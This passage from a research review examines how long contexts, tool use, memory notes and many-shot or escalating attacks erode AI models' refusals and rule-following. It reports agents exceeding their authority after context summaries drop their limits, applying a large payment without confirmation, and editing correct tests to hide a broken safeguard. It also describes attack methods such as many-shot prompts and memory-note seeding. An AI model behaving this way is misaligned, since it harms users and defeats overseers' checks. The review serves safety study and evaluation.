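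All 16 models gave safe answers less often with the document than without it. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%, GPT-4o from 73.7% to 40.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%. The experiment had no harmless control, but lost ability is a less likely explanation here than it was for the agents, because a confused answer would usually count as safe and raise these rates.

The scoring exaggerates the fall in safety. Lu and colleagues ran each pair of instruction and document twice, with the instruction before the document and after it, and counted the pair as safe only if both answers were. The short prompt had to pass only once. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, having to pass twice would lower Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 89.9% to 80.8%, which is 9.1 of the 12.2 points it lost. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives 55%, far above the observed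 13.4%. Two answers to the same instruction are probably not independent, so the correction is likely smaller.

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the document's subject or its length made the models less safe. In 400 of the pairs, they replaced the document with random words or a document about a different safety issue, keeping the length the same. All four models were least safe with the original, relevant document. For the two Llama models the differences were fairly small, so long text of any kind caused most of the drop in safety. Relevance mattered more for GPT-4o and its smaller version.

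A second experiment is consistent with this. It cut contexts of over 8,000 words down to their most relevant paragraphs and varied how many were kept. The Llama models became steadily less safe as the text grew. The GPT-4o models' safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then barely changed, so for them a short relevant extract reduced safety about as much as the whole document.

These results also give some reason to run a benign-length test in addition to a short-prompt test. Among the eight closed models, the safety rankings on instructions alone and with documents nearly agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.90. Among the eight open models, the correlation is about 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, ranked second of the open models on instructions alone and seventh with documents. Short prompts were therefore a poor guide to safety with a document attached for these open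 models, though eight is a small sample and all of them date from 2024 or earlier.

### A hundred and twenty-eight blanks

Some harmless additions are as small as padding tokens, the blank symbols that software uses to fill out shorter prompts when a computer processes several at once. The software normally hides these tokens from the model. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) deliberately left them visible, as happens through a common programming mistake, and put up to 128 of them in front of prompts to ten small open models.

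They report safety results for one of the ten models, Llama-3.1-8B, on 200 harmful requests. It mostly refused with fewer than 32 blanks, but with 128 it gave harmful answers to 77.5% of the requests. Several older or smaller models began to write nonsense as the blanks increased, but Llama-3.1-8B wasn't among those severely affected, and the judge counted harmful answers rather than missing refusals. The high rate is therefore unlikely to come from a broken model that had merely stopped refusing.

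A prompt with 128 extra tokens is still short, so this isn't really evidence about length. The blanks have an effect because a model almost never sees them in training, and random tokens may owe some of their effect to being similarly unusual. In Hadeliya and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1-nano kept more of its ability with fiction or encyclopedia articles around the task than with random tokens. A curve measured with random tokens could therefore overstate the effect of 100,000 tokens of ordinary prose.

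### Newer systems

The clearest test of dilution from 2026 used guardrails, which are separate models that scan prompts and answers for harmful content. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) placed short harmful texts inside Wikipedia passages. As the total length grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the share of harmful texts caught fell from 76% to 25%, averaged over 13 guardrails.

Chen and colleagues then filled the same lengths with copies of the harmful text, so the input grew without diluting it. Detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Most of the loss in the first experiment therefore came from the shrinking share of harmful text, and the rest from length or something related to it. On harmless inputs the guardrails were, on average, right about as often as before, so most hadn't simply stopped working, but a few had. WildGuard, the worst, detected 0.1% of harmful texts at the greatest length,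 and about 40% of its outputs there were unreadable. The best, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, still detected 69%.

A guardrail has to give one verdict on everything it reads, which is harder than answering a request in the last message. Finding dilution in guardrails doesn't show that it also happens in chat models, which may do better when the request is explicit. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests that condition at up to 64,000 tokens. But many deployed systems rely on both, and a long input could weaken the guardrail even if the chat model still refuses.

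There is less evidence on the chat models of 2026, and most of it is a by-product of other work. In *CyberDualEval* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra worked through 50 security tasks in stages, from analysing a flaw to exploiting it. It either began each stage with an empty context or kept the context from earlier stages. Keeping the context lowered the rate of correct refusals by 3.9 percentage points and left correct compliance with harmless requests unchanged. This makes the result easy to interpret, but on 50 tasks such a small difference could well be due to chance. The paper recommends testing with more runs, tasks and models.

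*GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well models simulate a text environment, and some Claude models refused a large part of it. Claude Opus 5 refused 40.7% of the items that reached back no more than 40 turns and 72.6% of those that reached back further. Nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. The increase may not reflect growing caution about harm, since it appeared in a test of simulation. The benchmark also did not vary distance while holding everything else fixed, so the items that reach back further may differ in subject. The gap had mostly disappeared in the successor model, Claude Opus 5.5, which refused 42.4% of the first group and 39.0% of the second.

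### An average over very little filler

A padding experiment measures the average effect of one kind of filler on one model. A developer can learn from it, for instance, that an agent like Grok 4 Fast shouldn't be given 100,000 tokens of any text, or that GPT-5.5 needs its rules repeated. But the effects differ so much between models, in both size and direction, that a result for one model poorly predicts the result for another.

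The averages also cover very few fillers. Hadeliya and colleagues generated their random padding from a fixed seed and gave the same padding to every model. Their error bars reflect differences between tasks and between repeated runs, not how much the refusal rate would change with a different string of random tokens. In the main LongSafety test, each instruction has a single context, so a bad result could come from the instruction or from the text around it.

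A better experiment would pair each harmful request with, say, fifty filler texts of the same kind and length, run each pairing several times, and report the spread across fillers along with the mean. The spread would show how much an attacker could gain by choosing among those fifty, but not how much they could gain by deliberately searching for the filler that most weakens refusals.

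## Studies of agents whose context grows through ordinary work

In a padding experiment, the researcher decides what to add to the context and how much. A working agent's context instead fills up with tool results, the agent's own earlier replies and the user's follow-up questions. Studies of working agents are therefore more realistic but harder to interpret, because an agent with a long context usually also has tools and a half-finished task, and any of the three could make it less safe.

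These studies also measure two different abilities: refusing a harmful request, and following a rule given earlier in the context while doing legitimate work. An agent could be good at one and bad at the other, so results on one shouldn't be treated as results on the other.

### The same harmful requests with and without tools

*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) measured refusal on about 7,900 harmful requests from three public benchmarks. Each request paired an image with a question, such as a photo of a pickpocket at work and a question about how to do the same. Eleven models that read both images and text responded to the requests without tools and again with four tools, which could label the image, zoom in, read any writing and run code. With tools, a model could reason, call a tool, read the result and repeat these steps as often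 as it chose. A judge model decided whether the final answer refused the request or at least warned about the risk, and it agreed with human labels on 97 of 100 sampled answers.

All 11 models had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools than without them. The average rose by 5.7 percentage points, from 32.3% to 38.0%. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6% to 16.8%, and GLM-5V-Turbo the largest, from 38.7% to 51.3%. Responses to individual requests changed in both directions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 545 requests with tools that it had refused without them, but refused 214 that it had answered without them.

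The increase doesn't seem to come from how the researchers set up the tools. Much shorter instructions gave nearly the same increase for the five closed models (3.8 points instead of 4.2). Google's own tool-using version of Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers couldn't adjust, failed to refuse 48.2% of requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. The study didn't measure how useful the harmful answers were, so it can't show how much harm the extra failures would do.

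The models ranked in almost the same order with and without tools, with a rank correlation of 0.95 between the two sets of failure rates. A buyer who saw only the results without tools would therefore have picked almost the same models. But every model failed more often with tools, so those results underestimate the failure rates a developer should expect when models use them.

### Does dilution explain the extra failures?

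Takehi and colleagues suggest that dilution is part of the cause, because each tool result puts more material between the harmful request and the answer. If so, failures to refuse should increase with the number of tool calls. They tested this only on requests that a model had refused without tools. The model almost never failed to refuse these when it called no tools, and failures became steadily more common with one call, two calls, and three or more.

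This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models chose how many tools to call. A model that immediately recognises a harmful request can refuse without zooming in on the picture, so most of its refusals come at zero calls. If it has already settled on helping, it keeps calling tools until it has an answer. Failures would then increase with the number of calls even if the tool results had no effect on the decision. An experiment could avoid this problem by randomly assigning the number of tool calls (zero, one or three) that a model must make for each request.

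Restating the request was a more direct test. Whenever a model had used a tool and then given its final answer, the researchers discarded that answer, sent the original question and image again without mentioning safety, and had the model answer without further tool calls. Failures to refuse fell by 7.6% on average, and they fell for every model on every benchmark. It is unclear from the paper whether the 7.6% is relative or in percentage points. A relative fall of 7.6% from 38.0% would be 2.9 points, about half of the increase that came with tool use, while a fall of 7.6 points would more than cancel that increase.

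In either case, restating the request is easy and seems to help. The improvement is less clear evidence of dilution, because the model also got a new user message to respond to and could no longer call tools, and either change might have made it more likely to refuse. A control in which the new message asked for an answer without repeating the request would show how much the repetition contributed.

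The remaining test used a fake zoom tool that always returned the original image. Models failed to refuse 34.2% of requests with the fake zoom and 34.0% with the real one. If real zooming caused failures by cropping out the harmful part of the picture, the fake tool should have caused fewer. Takehi and colleagues conclude that calling a tool matters more than what it returns.

That result is compatible with dilution by volume, since the fake zoom also adds an image to the context with every call. It fits less well with the idea that the model fails because the harmful request has become less prominent. The fake zoom repeats the original image, which often carries part of the harmful meaning, shortly before the model answers. This should work a little like restating the request, yet it didn't reduce failures at all. Perhaps restating helps because it repeats the question, or perhaps because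 it adds a new user message.

The main rival to dilution is that having tools makes a model less likely to refuse, however short the context. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, tested this on eight open models with harmful requests from AgentHarm. They kept the requests the same and changed the setting in steps:

| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B refuses | gpt-oss-20b refuses |
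|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% | 99.8% |
| Instructions that encourage tool use, but no tools | 96.3% | 98.1% |
| Tools available, but the model is told to reply in text | 39.5% | 82.6% |
| Tools available, and the model is told to use them | 9.6% | 79.4% |

Making tools available lowered refusals in all eight models, by between 8.5 and 54.5 points, before any tool had returned a result. The tool descriptions lengthened the prompt somewhat, but no history had built up before the request. The exact size of each drop is uncertain because the researchers used a judge model for the settings without tools and checked for harmful tool calls in the settings with them.

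Here the ranking did change. The rank correlation between refusal in ordinary chat and refusal when told to use tools was only about 0.24, partly because most of the models had similar refusal rates in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) likewise found that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted whether it would make an unsafe tool call. The ranking may have been much more stable in Takehi and colleagues' study because their models used tools only to look at a picture before answering in text, whereas these agents acted through their tools.

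Earlier work on retrieval, in which an agent looks up documents before answering, also suggests that the amount of text isn't the main problem. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) gave five models, four of them small and open, access to Wikipedia or the web. With Wikipedia, GPT-4o-mini's refusals on one set of harmful requests fell from 96% to 85%. They report that such losses depended little on how much the agent retrieved or how accurate it was.

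The software around a model can also affect its safety. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested the same model inside different scientific agents. DrugAgent raised the attack success rate by 70 points, while STELLA left it unchanged. Measurements inside models, such as those in *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), also link tool descriptions to weaker refusal signals.

So an agent's refusals can weaken without any dilution, and Takehi and colleagues' results don't show how much dilution adds. A developer who pastes 50,000 tokens of logs into a chat and sees no failures has learned little about how an agent would behave after collecting the same logs with its own tools.

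### Rules that lose their hold during a task

Shen and colleagues tested whether agents remember a rule over a long conversation, and found that they often broke it unless the user repeated it. None of the tasks involved a harmful request. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to back up a data file before deleting it. The two then exchange 84 messages about Kyoto's writers and Bauhaus architecture before the user asks the agent to go ahead with the deletion. Software checks whether the agent made the backup first, so no judge model is needed.

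Comparing matched runs with and without the rule repeated can separate failures caused by forgetting the rule from failures on tasks the agent can't do safely even with a reminder. Shen and colleagues count a failure as GHOST (Governance Hazard from Overlooked Safety Constraints across Turns) only if the agent completes the task safely with the rule repeated and unsafely without it. GPT-5.5 failed this way in 11.5% of matched pairs (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%), and Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, did so in 27.8%.

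Even a moderate failure rate adds up over a long deployment of ordinary work, without an attacker making repeated attempts. The researchers prove that if an agent's chance of breaking a rule never falls below some fixed level above zero, it will almost surely break the rule eventually. If ten resumed tasks each independently carried GPT-5.5's 12.4% risk of breaking an unrepeated rule, the chance of at least one violation would be about 73%.

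Their tests of remedies suggest that models often fail to recall the relevant rule when they resume a task. Qwen3.5-4B completed 31.1% of tasks unsafely when it had to recall the rule itself. A general reminder to follow all earlier requirements lowered this only to 28.0%. When a system stored each rule as the user stated it and repeated the relevant one next to the resumed request, the rate fell to 4.3%. A program that checked every proposed action against the stored rules did slightly better, at 2.1%. With both the restated rules and the checks, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in 515 runs, and the share of tasks it completed safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%.

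The agent could evidently follow the rule when it was close to the request, as we would expect if dilution were the cause. Another possible explanation is that, after 84 messages about other subjects, the agent took a request that didn't mention a backup to mean that the user no longer wanted one. The omission isn't enough by itself, since GPT-5.5 rarely broke the rule after a short conversation, even without a reminder, but the omission and the long gap together might be. Asking the agent just before it acted which rules still applied would help distinguish forgetting from reinterpretation.

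### Do prohibitions fade faster than requirements?

Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that models stop following some rules much sooner than others. Twelve models helped debug a web application in 4,416 trials. On the second turn, each model read a file with eight rules, three about what every reply must include and five about what it must avoid. After 5 to 25 turns of ordinary investigation, the user asked for a detailed incident report, and software checked the report against the rules.

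Gamage's main example is Mistral Large 3. These are its results without any extra material in the context, at 30 trials per turn:

| Rule | Kept at turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Don't use bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Don't use code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
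| Don't use headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| Don't use the first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Don't use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

All the rules concern formatting, so this study measures memory for rules rather than refusal. Gamage chose them because software can check them reliably, and argues that "never use bullet points" has the same structure as "never disclose internal hostnames". Gamage acknowledges that this comparison is untested. A model might well treat a rule about hostnames as more important than one about bullet points.

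Even for formatting, the claim about prohibitions is too broad. Most of the decline came from the rule against bullet points and a smaller part from the rule against code blocks, while the other three prohibitions held up well. Requirements didn't always persist, since Qwen 3.5 included the audit tag in fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in all of its trials without extra material, so this kind of decay isn't inevitable in a long conversation.

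Gamage attributes the decline to dilution, but the same pattern could appear if the model copies its earlier replies. Each reply that includes the incident number gives the model another example to follow, whereas a reply that avoids bullet points gives it no visible example, and a single lapse gives it a bad one. Gamage recognises this problem and suggests replacing the model's earlier replies with perfectly compliant ones, but hasn't run that experiment.

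The study also tested whether the amount of extra text or its content caused the violations. In one condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 tools for managing cloud servers, roughly 10,000 tokens in all. A control condition used descriptions of 20 neutral monitoring tools, and these descriptions were somewhat longer on average. The control reproduced 38% of the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B. If length alone mattered, the control should have caused at least as many violations, so this is evidence against dilution by volume, at least in those two models. Gamage didn't run the control on Mistral Large 3 or the other models in which prohibitions decayed.

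The paper recommends repeating the rules at least every 7 turns for Qwen 3.5 and every 10 for Mistral Large 3. It says this restores compliance but reports no experiment that tests it. Shen and colleagues' results are better evidence that repeating a rule works, if it is the right rule.

### Rules that disappear from the context

In longer runs, the agent may break a rule because the rule is no longer in its context. When a context grows too large, the software around the agent can replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) explains that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule that exists only in the context is lost if the summary leaves it out.

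*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether summarizing an agent's context makes it more likely to exceed its authority on legitimate tasks that give it the opportunity. The agents never did so with the full context or with a summary that kept the limits on what they were allowed to do. When the summary omitted those limits, they exceeded their authority in 87% of runs.

*Governance Decay* (2026) also attributes rule violations in long runs to deletion and contrasts this with Gamage's dilution account. The two explanations may apply to different runs. Gamage's trials peaked at around 35,000 tokens and Shen and colleagues' conversations were much shorter, and in both studies the rule remained in the context. A developer who tests an agent over several hours should record whether compaction occurred and what the summary kept. Otherwise, a failure caused by a bad summary could be mistaken for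 a failure of the model. *Governance Decay* also studies an attack that biases the summary towards dropping a rule, so an attacker may be able to exploit a weakness that shows up in ordinary work.

### Harmless chores that become a standing permission

An agent can also keep following an instruction after it should have stopped. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that write notes for themselves and read them in later sessions. In the first session, the user asks for a minor chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it to go ahead without checking. The agent finishes the chore and writes a note.

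The agent then starts a fresh session with the note in its context and receives a task where a mistake would be serious. In one case, the user asks it to apply a payment configuration for about $1.2 million. The money would go to an unfamiliar account, which the agent can see if it looks closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised the problem with the user in all ten runs without a note, but applied the configuration in all ten runs with a note that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

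Across 200 such scenarios, the average rates of unsafe action were:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | The agent's own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

In this study, the agent applies a permission for one small chore to tasks that the user never had in mind. The study doesn't measure refusal, because the user's request is usually legitimate and the agent should only check before acting. It doesn't measure forgetting either, because the agent's instructions tell it to be careful with irreversible actions and the context is too short to obscure that rule.

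Part of the problem is how agents write the notes. A judge model rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But notes it rated as relatively narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, so checking the wording of notes wouldn't be enough to prevent the failure. The transcripts, which contain exactly what the user said, also raised the rate of unsafe actions for every model.

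The amount of history mattered much less than its content. In another experiment, agents rightly repaired outdated software tests and kept notes on how they did it. They then encountered a correct test that was failing because a safeguard, such as a permission check, was broken. Claude Sonnet 5 altered the test to hide the fault in 3.2% of runs without memory and in 54.2% of runs with notes from one repair session. The rate rose to 82.3% after ten sessions and was 79.7% after fifteen.

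*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) found something similar for harmful requests. Harmless personal memories made models more likely to comply mainly when the memories and the request shared a theme. For example, memories of financial stress could make a harmful request about money seem justified. The amount of memory didn't explain the effect.

Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke this failure, so their rates don't measure how often it happens in practice. However, their results show how much a short test can miss. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 each acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs, but with notes, Sonnet 4.6's rate was 80.1% and Fable 5's was 4.9%. An attacker with access to an agent's sessions could also deliberately request the same chores to try to produce the same notes, and a filter that looks for malicious text would find nothing to block.

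## Experiments with contexts built to wear down refusals

An attacker who can write part of the context can try to weaken a model's refusals directly, without waiting for ordinary work to weaken them. One approach is the many-shot attack, which puts invented examples of compliance before the question the attacker wants answered. These examples appear where the model's own earlier replies would be.

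Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, showed how strongly this works with hundreds of examples. Earlier researchers had tried a handful, which was all that fitted into the context windows of early 2023. These are some of the results for Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from that year, on four categories of harmful request:

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Regulated content |
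|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

A classifier that detects refusals scored the answers, so some of those it counted as harmful may have been of little use to an attacker. The percentages are all multiples of 1/256, which suggests 256 attempts per cell. A developer who had stopped at four examples would have seen no violent answers in 256 attempts and could have put a 95% upper bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, but the rate was 39.1% at 205 examples.

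The attack's success depended on the content of the examples as well as their number. It failed on requests about deception when all the examples came from the discrimination category, but worked on them when the examples came from every category except deception. Length alone was therefore not enough, although researchers still dispute whether the examples have to be harmful at all.

### The intercept and the exponent

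Counting harmful answers is a poor way to study an attack that almost never works with few examples, because most cells in the table would be zero. Anil and colleagues instead measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, which they could do even when the model was very unlikely to give it. If $P(n)$ is that probability after $n$ examples, its negative logarithm, averaged over requests, follows a power law:

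$$-\log P(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

A lower value on the left means a more likely harmful answer. When $K$ is zero, the intercept $C$ is the value after one example, so a higher $C$ means a model that is harder to attack with a short prompt. The exponent $\alpha$ measures how fast further examples wear that resistance down. $K$ is a floor on the left side, so $P$ can't rise above $e^{-K}$ however many examples the attacker adds.

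Suppose a harmful answer consists of one word, and that $C = 8$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $K = 0$. After one example, the probability is $e^{-8}$, or about 0.03%. After 16 examples, $C\,n^{-\alpha}$ is $8/4 = 2$ and the probability is $e^{-2}$, or 13.5%. The table compares this invented model with two retrained versions, one with twice the intercept and one with half the exponent:

| Examples | Original model | $C$ doubled to 16 | $\alpha$ halved to 0.25 |
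|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.9% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| 1,024 | 77.9% | 60.7% | 24.3% |

(The one-word answer keeps the arithmetic simple. The probability of any particular long answer is tiny even for a model that complies every time, because it could word its help in so many ways. For long answers, the formula shows how quickly the model is shifting towards compliance but doesn't give the attack success rate.)

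Doubling the intercept makes the model look almost 3,000 times safer after one example, but an attacker can cancel that gain by using four times as many examples. Halving the exponent gives much better protection at 256 or more examples without improving the one-example result, so a developer who tested only short prompts would pick the wrong version.

### Why a delay isn't a cure

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training, both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, raised the intercept in real models and left the exponent about the same. Training on many-shot prompts themselves had much the same result. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a summary for general readers, says that such training "merely delayed" the attack.

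A delay may still be useful. In the invented example, doubling $C$ multiplies the number of examples needed by $2^{1/\alpha}$, which is four when $\alpha$ is 0.5 but 1,024 when $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the attacker needs more examples than the context window can hold, the attack fails in practice. Anil and colleagues accept that this could be enough for models with a bounded window.

They doubt it would last, though, because combining the many-shot attack with some other attacks lowers the intercept again, so a shorter prompt is enough. Context windows have also grown. Anil and colleagues' longest prompts contained nearly 70,000 tokens, and at roughly 340 tokens per example, a million-token window would hold about 3,000 examples. They saw no sign that the rate of harmful answers was leveling off at the lengths they tried.

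The same power law appeared when the model learned harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, from examples in its prompt. Anil and colleagues suspect that many-shot attacks simply use this ability, called in-context learning. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family tended to learn faster from examples, including harmful ones.

If they are right, that is a reason to doubt that safety in harmless long contexts predicts safety in contexts built to wear down refusals. Failures after server logs or random tokens mostly look like failures to keep track of information in the context. A many-shot attack works because the model uses its context very well. A model that gets better at using long contexts could therefore refuse more reliably after 50,000 tokens of logs and less reliably after two hundred examples of compliance.

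### Many-shot attacks on newer models

Later models have generally done better. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried many-shot attacks on two OpenAI models that reason at length before they answer, o1-preview and o1-mini. The attacks succeeded on less than 5% of harmful requests and on up to 25% of reworded versions of them. The researchers found it fairly unclear which answers to the reworded versions broke the rules.

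To avoid that ambiguity, they also used arithmetic problems. The model had to solve each problem while ignoring everything inside a marked block of text, which the attacker filled with examples of wrong answers. The attack worked better with longer blocks, consistent with the power law. But at any fixed length, its success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. More reasoning didn't seem to help with the reworded harmful requests, perhaps because reasoning can't settle cases that the rules leave open.

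In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the attack with 256 examples and no added defence succeeded 10.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.1% on DeepSeek-V3. Both rates were still rising with the number of examples. The attack succeeded far more often on two small open models, peaking at 63.5% on Llama-3.1-8B and 39.5% on Qwen2.5-7B. It isn't clear how many examples those peaks took, because both are at 32 examples in the paper's main table, but in its text the Llama peak is at 64 and the Qwen peak is at 256.

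The same paper compares many-shot attacks with escalation. On one public set of harmful requests, many-shot attacks with 32 examples succeeded 10.2% of the time on GPT-4o and 10.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversations that escalated step by step succeeded 46.0% and 57.0% of the time. The comparison is uneven because 32 examples is a mild attack, but it shows that a model can do well against one kind of context built to wear down refusals and badly against another. Developers may also have put more work into defending against many-shot attacks. Anthropic had already briefed its competitors and added mitigations to its own systems when it published its finding on these attacks.

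The evidence is more limited for the models of late 2026. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested six fixed disguises for harmful requests, one of which puts a few examples before the request. Together, the disguises succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. Another model, acting as an adaptive attacker, succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of requests, respectively. The near-zero rates for the fixed disguises are encouraging, but they are not evidence about prompts with hundreds of examples, since Claude 2.0's rate was also near zero with four examples.

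### When earlier compliance leads to more

Experimenters set the number of examples in a many-shot prompt, so these studies are good evidence about causes. If a model complies more often after 128 examples than after eight, something about the added text must be responsible. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, comes closer to identifying the cause. Attack success rose with the number and share of harmful examples, and harmless examples lowered it. These results fit Wolf and colleagues' theory of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved source.

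In a real conversation, the earlier compliance would come from the model itself. If an attacker gets a small concession at the third message, that concession becomes a genuine example in the context and may make the next one easier to get. This effect is harder to test than that of a many-shot prompt, because conversations with early concessions probably had a more persuasive attacker or a request near the edge of the rules, and either could also cause later concessions. Takehi and colleagues' counts of tool calls had the same weakness.

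### A hundred messages of pressure

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, pressured models for much longer than most studies do. They tested three open models on two harmful objectives: getting medical guidance that should come from a professional and getting information about building weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who never gave up on the objective. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

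They measure length by depth, which counts messages from both sides after the opening request. The model's first reply is at depth 1, its sixth at depth 11 and its 51st at depth 101. In the short conversations, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every turn, and the researchers followed every branch to depth 11, starting from ten random seeds. Branching to depth 101 would have been impossible, so in the long conversations they followed 2,500 single paths for each model and objective. The share of safe replies fell in every case:

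| Model and objective | Depth 1 | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The starting rates are uncertain because each comes from only 20 replies, two first replies from each of ten seeds. A rate of 85% is 17 out of 20, and even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 86%. Still, the models behaved well when asked once and badly when asked repeatedly, and the fall is much too large for this uncertainty to explain.

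Most of the drop in refusals came while the context was still short, so it is unclear how much length contributed. The refusal rate fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first ten messages after the initial reply, and by another 16 to 23 points over the next ninety. The first six replies probably add up to no more than a few thousand tokens, far fewer than the padding that Hadeliya and colleagues used.

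Salmani and Lewis say they haven't isolated the effect of length, which would have required a harmless conversation of the same depth with the harmful request at the end. If safety had fallen to 40% after ten messages about gardening, the cause would be length or conversation in general, whereas if it had stayed at 95%, the cause would be the pressure. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that safety at the first turn doesn't last under attack, but it can't show how a model's performance in long harmless contexts relates to its performance under attack.

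Even a model whose resistance never weakens could produce a curve like this. Suppose that a refusing model has a 13% chance of giving way at each reply, and that once it gives way, all its later replies are unsafe. It is as hard to persuade at the sixth reply as at the first, yet only 43% of its sixth replies are safe, because the user has had six chances. Salmani and Lewis kept counting after the first unsafe reply, so conversations that went wrong early could continue to lower the score. In this simple form, the explanation fails at greater depth, where it predicts that about 0.1% of replies would be safe, but they observed 15% to 44%. Some conversations must have recovered, or some must have been much more resistant than others.

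Using the same model as both user and assistant causes a further problem, because each assistant faced a different attacker. Salmani and Lewis did this so that neither side would have a more capable model, but Gemma's lower scores may reflect either a weaker assistant or a more persuasive user. This matters little for their main finding, since they didn't set out to rank the models, but it would be a serious problem for anyone using the table for the weak form of the inference.

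### Milder questions, worse answers

Salmani and Lewis argue that the history of the conversation, and not just the latest message, makes the replies unsafe. They also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages. Early on, it labelled many of them unsafe. After a depth of 30 to 40, it labelled around half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, while the assistant's replies stayed less safe than the user's messages and got worse towards the end. If the assistant had been responding only to the latest message, milder messages should have brought safer replies. Salmani and Lewis infer that earlier requests and the assistant's own earlier concessions kept influencing what it wrote.

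They also warn against overinterpreting this. A message that the classifier labels safe can still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. "Could you expand on the second point?" is harmless by itself, but its meaning depends on what the second point was. In that case, the history matters because the assistant needs it to understand the request, and it need not have worn down the assistant's willingness to refuse.

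The classifier could also contribute to the problem. Salmani and Lewis note that a judge scoring a full conversation may be influenced by its increasingly adversarial content, so it might mark a bland reply as unsafe because everything before it was about weapons. It could also miss an unsafe reply through the kind of dilution that *LongGuard* found in guardrails.

Researchers could separate these explanations by editing the history. They could take a conversation at depth 40, replace the assistant's concessions with refusals, leave the user's messages unchanged and generate the next reply. If the assistant now refused, its earlier compliance was a cause of its later compliance. The final user message would have to make sense without the deleted answers. If it asked about "the second point" in one of them, for example, the assistant might refuse only because that point was no longer in the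 context.

### Would another judge have seen the same decline?

*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 against an attacker model for up to ten rounds on five harmful objectives. All three models also scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (complete, usable help). Each judge saw the objective and the latest reply but none of the earlier rounds, which rules out the contamination that Salmani and Lewis worried about. An attack counted as successful if at least two judges gave a score of 4 or 5.

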